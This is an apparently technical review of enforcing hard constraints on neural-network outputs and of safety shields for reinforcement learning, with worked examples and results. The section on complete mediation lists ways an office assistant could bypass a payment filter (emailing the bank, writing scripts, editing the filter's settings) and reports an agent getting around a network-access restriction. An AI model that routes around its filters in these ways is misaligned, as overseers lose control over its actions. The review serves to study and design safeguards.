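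A projection can also act on a whole probability distribution. *End-to-End Probabilistic Framework for Learning with Hard Constraints* (Utkarsh, Maddix and colleagues, 2025) presents ProbHardE2E, a system for forecasts that must obey exact rules. Suppose a company forecasts sales of 60 in the north, 50 in the south and 100 in total. The regional forecasts add up to 110, which is 10 more than the forecast total. If the projection treats all three figures alike, each changes by about 3.3. But the distance can also account for each figure's uncertainty. If the southern forecast has a variance of 8 and the others 1, a projection weighted by variance gives 59, 42 and 101.

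The system might draw a sample that breaks the rule even if the average forecast obeys it. For linear equations such as this one, Utkarsh and colleagues give an exact formula for the mean and covariance of the projected distribution, and every sample from it adds up correctly. Nonlinear rules have no such formula, so their method approximates the projected distribution during training and can project individual samples when it makes forecasts.

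### Rules that hold only in the limit

Some methods get closer to the permitted set with every step but may stop before they reach it. *DC3* (2021), by Donti, Rolnick and Kolter, is a well-known example. The network outputs some of the numbers, and the program computes the rest from the equations they must satisfy, which is called completion. For instance, if two payments must add up to exactly €1,000, the network chooses Adler's payment and Brandt receives the remainder. The program then corrects broken inequalities by gradient descent. According to *SOMTP* (2024), each correction follows the gradient of the squared violation and adjusts the computed numbers so that the equations continue to hold.

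Suppose Adler must receive between €650 and €700, and the network outputs €900. The violation is 200, so the gradient of its square is 400. With a step size of 0.25, the payment falls to €800, then €750, then €725. After ten steps it is still about 20 cents too high. With a step size of 1.25, the payment overshoots to €400, then jumps to €1,025, and it moves further from the permitted range with every step.

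The dependence on step size causes trouble in practice. *Pinet* reports that on problems with 1,000 variables, DC3's training diverged at the default settings, and the network could learn only after the step size was reduced to 10⁻⁸. Min and Azizan list DC3's guarantee as asymptotic and limited to linear rules. *DC3* fairly describes the method as a way to find approximate solutions quickly.

Completion can also fail if the network always chooses the same variable and leaves the program to compute the other, as Min and Azizan illustrate with the equation x·y₁ + (x − 1)·y₂ = 1. At x = 0, the equation fixes y₂ and leaves y₁ free, so the program can't compute y₁ from y₂. At x = 1, it fixes y₁ and leaves y₂ free, so the program can't compute y₂ from y₁.

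*Pinet* also stops after a finite number of iterations. Its last step projects onto the equations, so they hold exactly, apart from rounding. The inequalities hold only approximately, although more iterations can bring the result arbitrarily close to the true projection. In its experiments, *Pinet* counted a solution as acceptable if it violated no rule by more than 0.001. If a designer can prove that the error never exceeds one cent, the program can still enforce a hard limit of €1,000 by projecting onto a limit of €999.99. Without such a bound, the method does not meet the definition of hard exclusion.

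By contrast, the single-rule formula and Min and Azizan's formula for several rules satisfy the rules on every input, with no step size to tune. RAYEN does too, by moving a forbidden output in a straight line towards a fixed point inside the permitted set until the output reaches the boundary. However, RAYEN requires the permitted set to be the same for all inputs.

### Why training can stall

Training usually works better if the projection is in place from the start, as *Pinet*'s comparison suggested. *Learning to Price Electricity for Optimal Demand Response* (2026) offers one explanation. A network trained without the projection may learn a complicated internal solution that becomes permitted only after projection. This increases the risk of overfitting, where a network fits its training data but does badly on new inputs. The paper also distinguishes a projection layer from projected gradient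 descent, an older method that projects the variables being trained. In a neural network those variables are the weights, and it is unclear what limits on the weights would keep the outputs permitted.

But a projection layer can make learning harder, because it maps many raw outputs to the same permitted output. Under the €1,000 limit, (800, 600) and (900, 700) both become (600, 400). Moving the raw output from one to the other doesn't change the payments, so the gradient in that direction is zero.

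Suppose the best payments would be €400 to Adler and €200 to Brandt, and training minimises the squared distance from them. At (600, 400), the gradient of this loss with respect to the payments is (400, 400), so both payments should fall. To get the gradient for the raw output, training multiplies this by the matrix of the projection's derivatives:

I − aaᵀ/‖a‖² = (½, −½; −½, ½).

The result is (0, 0). The better payments are permitted, but an update based on this example alone leaves the network where it is.

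Min and Azizan proved that the same can happen with their formula for several rules. The gradient vanishes whenever the change in output that would reduce the loss fastest lies entirely in directions set by the broken rules. They showed this with a small network whose second output could be at most 0.9. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a single training example, the network got stuck at the boundary although its target was further inside. Adding another example freed the network because that example's gradient changed the shared weights. A learning rate of 0.1 also worked with the single example. They expect the problem to be rare in practice because networks normally train on many examples at once. They also suggest a warm start, in which the network first trains without the projection but with a penalty for broken rules, so that more of its raw outputs are permitted when the projection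 begins.

In reinforcement learning, the projection also affects which actions the system tries. Krasowski and colleagues point out that it moves every forbidden proposal to the boundary of the permitted set, so the system explores the boundary much more than the interior. One remedy they describe is a penalty that grows with the distance between the proposed action and the executed one. If the penalty is the squared distance, its gradient at the raw output (800, 600) is (400, 400), which points in the direction that the projection removes. The penalty can therefore bring the raw output back inside the set, while the projection still guarantees that the payments are permitted.

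Another approach is to change the projection so that no two raw outputs end up at the same point. Schneider and Kuhn (2026), in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, start from a fixed point c strictly inside a convex permitted set. As in RAYEN, they pull a forbidden output y back along the line to c until it reaches the boundary at q(y). If y is permitted, q(y) is y itself. They then move the result a little further towards c:

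P(y) = c + r · (q(y) − c).

The factor r grows with the distance of y from c but stays below 1. For example, the permitted interval might run from −1 to 1, with c = 0 and r = 0.5 + 0.5y²/(y² + 1), one of the proposed forms. A raw output of 3 then becomes 0.95, and one of 10 becomes about 0.995. An ordinary projection would send both to 1.

Schneider and Kuhn prove that this function is one-to-one and that its derivatives, where they exist, never reduce a nonzero gradient to zero. The gradient can still become very small. In the example, the slope is 0.03 at a raw output of 3 and about 0.001 at 10, so a network whose raw output is far outside the permitted set will return slowly. The function also changes permitted outputs, such as 0.5, which becomes 0.3. The method is therefore meant to be used from the start of training, since adding it to a trained network would alter outputs that were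 already fine. The output also never quite reaches the boundary, which is a drawback when the best decision is to use the whole budget.

They tested the method on portfolios of 11 assets, none of which could make up more than 25% of the total. The Sharpe ratio after trading costs (average return divided by its variability) was 0.70 with their method, 0.60 with RAYEN and 0.44 with ordinary projection. In a second test, the network distributed vehicles among 150 zones of a ride-sharing service. It served 84% of demand with the new method and 72% with ordinary projection. But RAYEN, DC3 and HardNet also reached 84%, and RAYEN sends many raw outputs to the same point, so being one-to-one can't be essential for this task, even if it helps with portfolios. Ordinary projection can also do well. *Pinet* uses it and solved the great majority of its test problems to within 5% of the best value.

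### What a projection leaves possible

A projection excludes every output outside the permitted set. Behaviour inside the set may still be harmful, so it matters for safety whether the projection also excludes any of it.

The argument starts with the universal approximation theorem. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any positive tolerance, some neural network stays within that tolerance of the function at every input. A single hidden layer is enough if it is sufficiently wide and its units apply a non-polynomial function. In mathematical terms, the networks are dense in the continuous functions.

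The theorem covers bad functions as well as good ones. Paying Adler €5,000 whatever the invoice says is a continuous function, so some network comes within a cent of doing it. Training only selects weights, and a large enough network has possible weights that come close to any given continuous behaviour. Training may make the €5,000 payment extremely unlikely, but training alone doesn't prove that such behaviour is impossible.

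If a filter after the network limits payments to €1,000, we can prove that the system will never pay €5,000. Whatever the network's weights, every payment will be permitted and at least €4,000 below that amount.

To show that nothing inside the set is lost, take a target function t whose values are all permitted. By the theorem, some unfiltered network f comes within the tolerance of t, although f may break the rules slightly at some inputs. Projection onto a convex set never increases the distance between two points, and it leaves permitted points unchanged, so P(t(x)) = t(x). Therefore

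‖P(f(x)) − t(x)‖ = ‖P(f(x)) − P(t(x))‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − t(x)‖.

The projected network is at least as close to the target as the original network. For example, if the target is (500, 400) and the raw output is (800, 600), the distance is about 361 before projection and 100 after.

Min and Azizan prove the inequality using the triangle formed by the raw output, its projection and the target. Because the set is convex, the angle at the projected point is at least 90 degrees, so the opposite side, from the raw output to the target, is the longest.

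The conclusion doesn't depend much on convexity. In any closed set, the nearest permitted point is no further from the raw output than the target is, because the target is also permitted. Projection can therefore at most double the distance to the target, and a network that is twice as accurate makes up for that. Without convexity, the nearest point may not be unique, and small changes in the raw output can make the projected output jump.

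Min and Azizan's formula for several rules doesn't always choose the nearest point, so it can increase the error. They show that the error grows by at most a factor of 1 + 2‖A⁺‖‖A‖, where ‖A‖ is the most that A can stretch a vector. For the two suppliers, this factor is about 6.2, so a raw output within 16 cents of a permitted target always ends up within €1 of it. If A changes continuously over a closed and bounded set of inputs, one factor works for all of them, and the projected networks can again approximate every permitted function. Schneider and Kuhn prove a similar theorem for their method, which can approximate functions with values on the boundary even though its outputs never reach the boundary.

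A projection removes all behaviour outside the permitted set K and none inside it, so it doesn't correct a K that is too broad. It allows an assistant that pays Adler €1,000 every hour for nothing, or one that does harm through a series of permitted outputs, just as it allows an honest one.

However, the theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, not how likely training is to find them. An assistant trained on honest examples may never come near the weights that would make it pay Adler for nothing. The projection also affects what training finds, as the vanishing gradients show, and a desirable behaviour can be just as hard to reach as a harmful one. To estimate the probability of harm, we would need evidence about the training, such as its data, rewards and test results.

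The approximation also leaves an error, which prevents some harms but not others. A fraudulent payment of €900 is still fraudulent if it is a cent off, but a forged six-digit code works only if every digit is right. If the program rounds each output to a whole digit, errors below 0.5 disappear and the forgery succeeds, but if it compares the raw numbers exactly, even a tiny error makes the forgery fail.

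Some versions of the theorem, including the one Min and Azizan use for general convex sets, limit only the average error over all inputs, so a network can still be far from the target on a small share of them. If a harm requires the right output on one particular input, these versions don't show that a network exists that can cause it.

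## Safety shields and how they are computed

Masks and projections enforce a permitted set of actions K(s), but they don't determine which actions belong in it. A safety shield is a filter that computes this set from a model of the environment. It excludes actions that cause no immediate harm but make later harm unavoidable.

### Harmless states with no way out

A filter that blocks an action only when the predicted next state breaks a rule can act too late. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff. One metre from the edge, at full speed, the car has broken no rule, but the brakes can no longer stop it in time. A filter therefore has to slow the car while the edge is still far away.

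Their main example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never run dry or fill up completely. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second. Between 0 and 1 litres flow out per second. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds.

Suppose the controller opens the valve at 95 litres. A second later the tank holds at most 97 litres, so a check of only the next state would allow the action. But the valve has to stay open for two more seconds. If nobody draws any water, the level can rise to 99 litres and then past 100. Even from 94 litres it could reach exactly 100, which is also forbidden. The shield must therefore block opening the valve above 93 litres. It must also block closing the valve below 4 litres, because three seconds of outflow could empty the tank.

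### Turning the rule into a game

To find such limits automatically, a program needs the rule in a form it can calculate with. It uses a safety automaton, which works like the automata for text formats but reads the trace of a run. The trace obeys the rule as long as the automaton stays in its safe states. For the valve rule, the automaton records the current setting and whether it has lasted one, two or at least three seconds, which makes six safe states. Switching too early leads to an error state that the automaton never leaves.

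Engineers often write the rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "next", and use a program to translate it into an automaton. This works for rules whose violations can always be detected after a finite number of steps.

The program also needs a model of how the environment can respond. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) models a similar tank with whole-litre levels from 0 to 100. Each second, 1 or 2 litres flow in if the valve is open and none if it is closed. In either case, 0 or 1 litre flows out.

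The program then combines the automaton and the model into one graph. Each state of the graph pairs an automaton state, such as "open for two seconds", with a model state, such as "95 litres". The graph for Alshiekh and colleagues' version of the tank has 602 states. One of them represents every violation of the rule, and another represents every case in which the environment does something the model rules out. The calculation treats the second as safe because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model.

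In Waga and colleagues' simulation, inflow and outflow are random, and when the valve is open, each of the four combinations has probability 1/4. The combined graph omits these probabilities and treats the environment as an opponent that can choose any outcome the model allows, including the worst. The result is a safety game, which the controller wins if play never reaches an unsafe state.

The shield makes the very cautious assumption that an opponent controls the inflow and outflow. If the controller opens the valve at 94 litres, the tank fills up only if the inflow is 2 litres and the outflow is zero for three seconds in a row. This has a probability of 1/64 in the simulation, but an opponent could choose it every time, so the shield blocks the action.

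### Growing the set of dangerous states

The office assistant can serve as a smaller example. The company's account holds €500 and must never be overdrawn. The assistant can place a small order for €400 or a large one for €800, and the supplier collects the money after shipping the goods. The rule depends only on the balance, so its automaton needs just one safe state and an error state. The combined graph has six states:

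| State | Situation | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €500 in the account, nothing ordered | wait | A |
| A | | place the small order | B |
| A | | place the large order | C |
| B | small order on its way | wait | B, or E if the supplier collects €400 |
| C | large order placed | cancel | A if the cancellation arrives in time, otherwise D |
| C | | wait | C, or D if the goods ship |
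| D | large order shipped | ask a client to pay €800 early | A if the client pays, otherwise F |
| D | | wait | F |
| E | €100 in the account | wait | E, or A if a client pays €400 |
| F | account overdrawn | none | F |

A check on the next state would permit the large order, because in C the account still holds €500.

A state is dangerous if the environment can force a violation from there, whatever the system does. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes how to find these states by working backwards. The program starts with the set X₀ of unsafe states and repeats one step:

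Xₖ₊₁ = Xₖ together with every state in which each available action has at least one possible outcome in Xₖ.

X₀ contains only F. The first round adds D, because waiting leads to an overdraft and the client may refuse to pay early. The second round adds C, because the goods may ship before the cancellation arrives or while the assistant waits. The computation stops after the third round, which adds nothing because the assistant can wait in A, and B and E lead only to each other and to A.

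An action is ruled out if any of its possible outcomes is bad, and a state is safe if at least one action remains. In a finite graph the process always ends, because every round except the last adds at least one state. The computing time grows in proportion to the size of the graph.

The remaining states, A, B and E, are the winning region W, from which the system can stay safe whatever the environment does. The shield permits an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in W:

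K(s) = {a : every possible outcome of a in state s lies in W}.

In A, the assistant may wait or place the small order, but not the large one. The overdraft is three steps away at that point, so a filter with a fixed lookahead would have to look at least that far. The chain could be much longer in a larger graph, but the winning region accounts for chains of any length because the backward computation continues until it finds no more dangerous states.

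### From each step to the whole run

The finished shield still checks only one step at a time, but it requires the next state to be in W, which is stricter than requiring that state to be harmless.

Suppose a run starts in W. Each state s in W has at least one action whose outcomes are all in W, because otherwise the backward computation would have added s to the dangerous states. K(s), the set of these actions, is therefore not empty. The shield allows only actions from K(s), so the next state is also in W, and the same argument applies again. The run therefore never leaves W, which contains no unsafe state.

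This proof by induction holds for runs of any length and any network weights. It establishes hard exclusion as long as the environment does only what the model allows. The shield needs no separate record of earlier steps, because the automaton's state contains everything about them that matters to the rule.

Alshiekh and colleagues also proved that the shield blocks no more actions than necessary. For every blocked action, they constructed an environment that fits the model and everything observed so far. In that environment, the action leads to a violation with positive probability, whatever the system does afterwards.

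A pre-shield gives the policy the list K(s) of permitted actions before it chooses, and a mask can enforce the list. A post-shield replaces the policy's chosen action if it falls outside K(s). Both restrict the system to the actions in K(s).

Pre-shields and post-shields differ in what the policy needs as input. In Alshiekh and colleagues' design, a policy with a pre-shield also receives the shield's state, such as how long the valve has been open, while a policy with a post-shield can work without it. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends that, when a post-shield replaces an action, the learner should credit the reward to the substitute, which earned it. It also points out that algorithms proven to converge still do so under a shield, provided the shield's restrictions don't change over time.

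### Continuous systems

A car's position and speed can take any value in a range, so a program can't list the states and build up the set of dangerous ones in rounds. Instead of a winning region, it uses an invariant set, in which every state has some action that keeps the system inside the set under any disturbance the model allows. If the set contains no unsafe state, a system that starts in it can be kept safe under those disturbances, just as in a winning region.

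Suppose a car is d metres from a cliff and moves towards it at v metres per second. Its brakes can reduce the speed by 5 metres per second each second, so it needs v²/10 metres to stop. The states with d ≥ v²/10 form an invariant set, because full braking keeps the car inside it. At 20 metres per second, the car has to start braking at least 40 metres before the cliff.

The control barrier functions that designers use with projections describe such a set by an inequality. Here we can take h = d − v²/10, which is zero or positive exactly when the car can still stop in time. The condition that h may not fall faster than αh per second becomes a limit on the acceleration:

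acceleration ≤ 5(αh/v − 1).

With α = 0.5 and a speed of 20, the car may still accelerate at 5 when the distance is 120 metres. At 60 metres it must brake at 2.5 or more, and at 40 metres at the full 5. The barrier function starts to slow the car well before full braking becomes necessary.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) describes model predictive shielding, which is used when there is a trustworthy backup controller but no known formula for an invariant set. Before each action, a program checks whether the backup controller could still bring the system into an invariant safe state within a fixed number of steps. If not, the backup controller takes over. This can interfere more than a full shield does, since an action may be safe only if followed by a manoeuvre that the backup controller would never make.

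### Shields that accept some risk

If a shield treats the environment as an opponent, it may have to forbid almost everything. A drone can't rule out a crash if other aircraft may fly in any way or if all its sensors might fail at once. A probabilistic shield instead uses a Markov decision process (MDP), a model that gives each outcome of an action a probability, and blocks an action only if its risk is too high.

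The risk of an action depends on what the system does next. The usual approach is to assume the safest possible behaviour from then on. Let pₙ(s) be the least achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps from state s. For an unsafe state it is 1. For any other state, p₀(s) = 0 and

pₙ(s) = the minimum over all actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · pₙ₋₁(s′),

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The program computes p₁ from p₀, then p₂ from p₁, and so on. The shield permits an action a if

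Σ P(s′ | s, a) · pₙ(s′) ≤ ε,

where ε is the limit on risk. The winning region now consists of the states with at least one such action.

The time horizon n has to be finite for many systems. A fault with a probability of 1 in 1,000 per minute is almost certain to occur within a week, so over an unlimited period there may be no action that meets the limit. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, add that errors in a learned model build up over a long horizon.

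If the horizon is too short, the risk calculation can miss the danger. In the ordering example, the earliest possible overdraft comes two steps after the large order, so a one-step horizon would give the order a risk of zero. Könighofer and colleagues warn that a system may then end up in a state where every action is risky. They recommend a horizon longer than the number of steps between one decision and the next.

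Suppose the cancellation arrives too late in 20% of cases, and a client refuses to pay early in 40%. The horizon is 20 steps and the limit is ε = 0.10. After placing the large order, the assistant's safest course is to cancel at once, ask a client to pay early if the goods ship anyway, and place no more large orders. The risk of this course is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, which is below the limit, so the shield permits the order.

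In C, the shield then allows only the cancellation. If the goods have a 0.5 probability of shipping on each day the assistant waits, waiting has a risk of 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.24. In D, even the safer action, asking a client, has a risk of 0.4, so no action meets the limit. The designer must define a fallback for such states, for example the safest available action.

Jansen and colleagues used a relative limit instead. Their shield permits an action if δ times its risk is no greater than the risk of the safest action, where δ is between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may be at most twice as risky as the safest one. This rule always permits at least one action, even in D. But in A, where waiting has no risk, it would block the large order for any δ above zero.

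The model can become very large. For the game PAC-MAN, Jansen and colleagues left out the dots the player collects, because they affect the score but not whether a ghost catches the player. This reduced one model from about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹². They also computed the risk from each ghost separately and combined the results.

Könighofer and colleagues compute the shield piece by piece while the robot operates, instead of computing all of it in advance. For example, a service robot that enters a corridor makes its next decision at the far end, so a program can evaluate the options there while the robot travels. The program considers only the situations that could arise by then, including all possible movements of other robots. If the computation takes longer than the journey, the robot must be able to wait.

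### When a permitted risk repeats

The shield's calculation starts afresh at every step. If the cancellation arrives in time, the assistant is back in A with €500 in the account. The large order again has a risk of 0.08, so the shield permits it again. Suppose the policy has learned that placing orders pays off, perhaps because the supplier gives out a discount code for each one. The probability of at least one overdraft over four orders is

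1 − (1 − 0.08)⁴ = 1 − 0.92⁴ ≈ 0.28.

This is almost three times the limit, even though four orders take at most 12 steps, which is within the 20-step horizon. The shield's arithmetic was correct. Each time, the assistant could have kept the future risk at 0.08 by placing no more large orders, but it placed another one. The harm came from a series of permitted actions, and a filter that judges each action by the current state alone could not prevent it.

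*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* discusses this problem with a similar example, in which the limit is 0.1 over four steps and a system can take a certain risky action only once without exceeding that limit. The shield could permit the action whenever the system can still meet the limit from that point on, permit it only if the system has not already taken it, or forbid it altogether.

The survey argues for judging each action without counting past risks, though it acknowledges that the system may then take the risky action at every step and exceed the limit. It describes shields that do count past risks as hard to compute and too conservative, because they restrict a system for dangers it has already escaped. Forbidding the risky action works in the small example, but in other systems every action carries some risk, so the shield would leave nothing to choose from.

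The survey's preference is reasonable if the company cares only about future overdrafts. If the first three orders have caused no overdraft, they no longer affect what happens next, so the company has no reason to treat the fourth differently. But if the company has promised its bank that an overdraft will occur in at most 10% of runs, a shield that doesn't account for the earlier orders can't ensure that the promise is kept, because the limit covers all four orders from the start.

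Jansen and colleagues acknowledged this weakness in 2018, noting that a series of bad choices could violate the rule with high probability under their shield. They considered a stricter version that assumes the worst possible behaviour after each action, but noted that it may permit no action. In the ordering example, the stricter version would block even waiting in A, because the assistant could place the large order later and do nothing to prevent the overdraft. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still ignores past risk to keep the computation manageable.

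The excess can be large. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) tested a variant of Jansen and colleagues' shield on a power-management problem with a limit of 0.01. One policy still reached an unsafe state with probability 0.479, the same as without a shield.

### Keeping a whole run within its limit

One remedy is to divide the limit among the steps in advance. *RECREG* (2026) proves that if a safe backup policy meets the overall limit ε from the start, and the risk budgets for all steps add up to at most ε, the whole run stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε. The proof uses the fact that the probability of at least one accident is never greater than the sum of the individual probabilities. With a limit of 0.10, an order with a risk of 0.08 leaves 0.02, which is too little for a second order with the same risk.

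In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) track risk more exactly by adding a risk level q to each state. This is the probability of an accident that the policy is still allowed from that state onward. At the start, q equals the limit for the whole run. Whenever the policy acts, it also assigns a risk level to every possible next state. The average of these levels, weighted by the probability of each state, must not exceed q. Each level must also be at least as high as the lowest achievable risk from its state, or a computed upper bound on that risk.

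Suppose the assistant starts in A with q = 0.10 and places the large order. This leads to C with certainty, so C can also have a level of 0.10. The assistant then cancels. With probability 0.2 it ends up in D, where the least achievable risk is 0.4, which uses up 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The remaining 0.02 is available for the return to A, which has probability 0.8, so the level in A is now at most 0.02/0.8 = 0.025, and the shield no longer permits an order with a risk of 0.08.

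Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved that any policy that bases its choices on the state and the risk level stays within the limit over the whole run, during and after training. They assume the safety-relevant probabilities are known. *ProSh* (2025) uses a similar budget without a known model, but it limits the expected cost of accidents, and the budget balances only approximately from one step to the next. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a risk budget to models whose transition probabilities are uncertain.

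The policy has to assign the risk levels itself because an ordinary shield can't always keep every policy within the limit while leaving every safe policy alone. Heck and colleagues proved that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a small model in which no ordinary shield can do both. Their proof uses a model with a random fork. For example, with a limit of 0.5, a coin toss might send the system left or right, with each side offering a harmless action and one that is certain to cause an accident.

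A policy that takes the fatal action only on the left or only on the right has a risk of 0.5, which is acceptable. A policy that takes it on both sides has a risk of 1. When a run goes left and the policy proposes the fatal action, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done on the right. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with the safe policy that takes it only on the left. If it permits the action, it must block the fatal action on the right, which interferes with the other safe policy.

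The problem doesn't arise when the limit is zero, because the fatal action is then unacceptable on either side. It also doesn't arise with Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' risk levels, because the policy has to assign a level to each side before the toss. It can give one side a level of 1 and the other a level of 0, but it can't give both a level of 1, because the average would exceed 0.5. However, the policy has to learn to assign risk levels, so a company can't simply add this kind of shield to a policy it has already trained.

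Heck and colleagues also looked for shields that work with any policy. Their optimistic shield keeps a running total of the extra risk the policy has taken, compared with the safest behaviour, and blocks risky actions when the total would exceed the budget. It assumes the policy would have acted as safely as possible on the paths that chance did not take. If that is wrong, the shield may let the policy exceed the limit. At the fork, it would permit the fatal action on both sides. Their pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the paths not taken. It keeps every policy within the limit, but in their tests it was far too restrictive.

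One practical design starts with a shield that permits only the safest actions, then adds further choices from a log of past runs. Each added choice includes the history that led to it, so the shield may permit an action after one series of events and block it after another. A program computes the highest risk that any policy could reach under the enlarged shield before accepting each choice, and rejects the choice if that risk exceeds the limit.

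At the fork, the shield therefore permits whichever fatal action comes first in the log and permanently blocks the other. The log can grow while the system is in use, but the program may update the shield only between runs. If it updated the shield during a run, it would accept the left-hand action whenever the coin sent the system left and the right-hand action whenever the coin sent it right, and an accident would be certain.

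## What the guarantee assumes and what it costs

The proof that a shielded system never leaves the winning region applies to a model. It holds for a real drone or bank account only if the model covers everything the environment can do, the filter has the correct state, a permitted action always exists, and every action passes through the filter.

### When the environment departs from the model

Krasowski and colleagues call a model conformant if it covers all behaviour of the real system that matters for safety, including disturbances. The model may be much simpler than the real system. It may also include behaviour that the real system never shows, which causes false alarms but does not weaken the guarantee.

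In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues prove how accurate a shield's model must be when the model is finite. To keep a system out of bad states, the shield needs a list of possible transitions that includes every real one, but their probabilities can be missing or wrong. If the shield must also keep a goal within reach, the list must also contain no false transitions. Otherwise, a robot might enter a long corridor to reach a charging station that exists only in the model. Shields that accept some risk also need the right probabilities, because they use them to calculate the risk.

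The shield for Alshiekh and colleagues' water tank permits opening the valve at 93 litres because the inflow in the model never exceeds 2 litres per second. If a worn valve lets in 2.5 litres per second and nobody draws any water, the tank is full after 2.8 seconds, before the valve may close again.

A departure from the model can also disable the shield for the rest of the run. Alshiekh and colleagues' calculation treats any contradiction of the model as safe, so once their shield's inputs reveal a contradiction, it permits every action, even if the inflow later returns to normal. A designer could use the contradiction, which proves that the model is wrong, to trigger an alarm or a backup controller. Krasowski and colleagues describe a similar precaution by Fulton and Platzer, who added a monitor that compares each observed transition with the model. A later version uses several candidate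 models and is safe as long as at least one of them is correct at all times.

For a car in traffic, a rule against collisions may be impossible to satisfy under a fully conformant model, because a truck can hit even a stationary car. According to Krasowski and colleagues, designers often weaken the specification to "legal" or "passive" safety, which ignores unavoidable violations that others cause. The guarantee is then only that the car never causes a collision, and other vehicles can still hit it.

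### When the filter has the wrong state

The car from the previous section needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If its distance sensor is accurate to within 2 metres, the filter can subtract 2 metres from every reading and remain sound. But if fog makes the sensor read 45 metres when the cliff is 35 metres away, the filter lets the car keep its speed for too long. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that a provably safe system also needs a verified perception module, whose errors stay within known bounds. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that a shield can keep a system out of states marked "collision" but can't ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

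Experiments in simulators can hide this problem. Alshiekh and colleagues tested a shield on Seaquest, a video game in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. The network learned from screen images, but the shield took the depth, the oxygen level and the number of rescued divers directly from the simulator.

Office software has perception errors too. Suppose the bank updates the displayed balance only overnight, so the account still shows €500 after a supplier has collected €400. The filter permits another €400 order, which leaves the account €300 overdrawn.

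If the designer knows that the state is uncertain, the shield can keep a list of all states that fit the observations and actions so far. Carr and colleagues call this list the belief support. The shield permits an action only if the system can stay safe afterwards, whichever state on the list is the real one. If an assistant can't tell whether the account holds €500 or €100, the shield blocks the €400 order.

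The shield needs at least one action that is safe in every state on the list, not just a different safe action for each state. Suppose a robot next to a pit has to move but can't tell whether the pit is on its left or its right. It could avoid the pit if it knew which side the pit was on, but no single move is safe in both cases. A shield therefore has to prevent the robot from getting into this kind of uncertainty.

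This makes the computation much larger. A model with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 possible lists, or more than a million for 20 states. Carr and colleagues used a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for solutions to logical formulas, to compute shields for six tasks on grids between 4×4 and 7×7. They observed no violations by the shielded systems, but unshielded systems still made unsafe choices even when they received the list of possible states as an extra input.

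### When no permitted action is left

The proof by induction starts from a safe state. If an engineer switches on the filter when the car is 30 metres from the cliff at 20 metres per second, full braking only slows it to 10 metres per second by the time it reaches the edge. The office assistant can usually wait, but if the company also forbids late payments, an invoice that falls due while the account is empty leaves the assistant with no permitted action.

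The program may also fail to find a permitted action that exists. Krasowski and colleagues found that small numerical errors could leave their projection without a solution, so they needed a fallback. A filter that plans a safe course several actions ahead can fall back on the rest of its old plan if it finds no new one.

Projection can make this problem worse, because an action at the edge of the permitted set often leads to a state with fewer permitted actions. Krasowski and colleagues observed that a few forbidden proposals in a row could shrink the set to almost nothing. They suggest projecting to a point some distance inside the set.

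### When an action bypasses the filter

In computer security, the principle of complete mediation requires every access to a protected resource to be checked. Krasowski and colleagues state an equivalent condition for reinforcement learning, where safety is guaranteed only if the filter sits between the system and its environment.

An engineer can check this fairly easily for a robot arm if all commands reach the motors through one controller. Office software has many more routes. The company may filter every call to the payment program, but the assistant might still be able to email payment instructions to the bank, write a script that a colleague later runs, or edit the filter's settings. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that an agent in a training run had got around a restriction on its network access.

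Hard exclusion holds whatever the network's weights are, but only for outputs that reach the filter. If some outputs bypass the filter, they depend entirely on what the network has learned.

### What filters cost in two control tasks

Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking in a setup designed to meet all four conditions. They used a pendulum with two state variables and a simulated quadrotor with six, which flew in a vertical plane under random disturbances. They trained five standard learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. All three methods used the same set of safe states, so the results depend on how each method altered the actions.

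On the pendulum, most combinations ended up with nearly the same reward, but the differences were larger on the quadrotor. The table gives the average results of finished policies for four of the algorithms, trained without a penalty except in the last column. Rewards closer to zero are better.

| Algorithm | Violation rate without a filter | Reward without a filter | Reward with random replacement | Reward with projection | Reward with random replacement and a penalty |
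|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | 0.94 | −0.86 | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.28 |
| PPO, discrete actions | 0.00 | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.11 |
| TD3 | 0.95 | −0.90 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.21 |
| SAC | 0.96 | −0.88 | −0.15 | −0.20 | −0.15 |

The filtered policies had no violations. For three of these algorithms, the filter also greatly improved the reward, because the unfiltered policies had not learned to stabilise the quadrotor at all.

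Discrete PPO is the exception. Without a filter, it had no violations in 30 test episodes, and its reward matched the best filtered result. Projection clearly made it worse. But 30 episodes without a violation are weak evidence of safety, since a policy that fails in 5% of episodes would pass that test about one time in five.

Replacement came first on average, but projection did better with continuous PPO. Masking results varied widely, from −0.16 with TD3, the best result for that algorithm, to −0.43 with continuous PPO. Krasowski and colleagues masked continuous actions by simple rescaling, so later methods such as the ray mask might do better.

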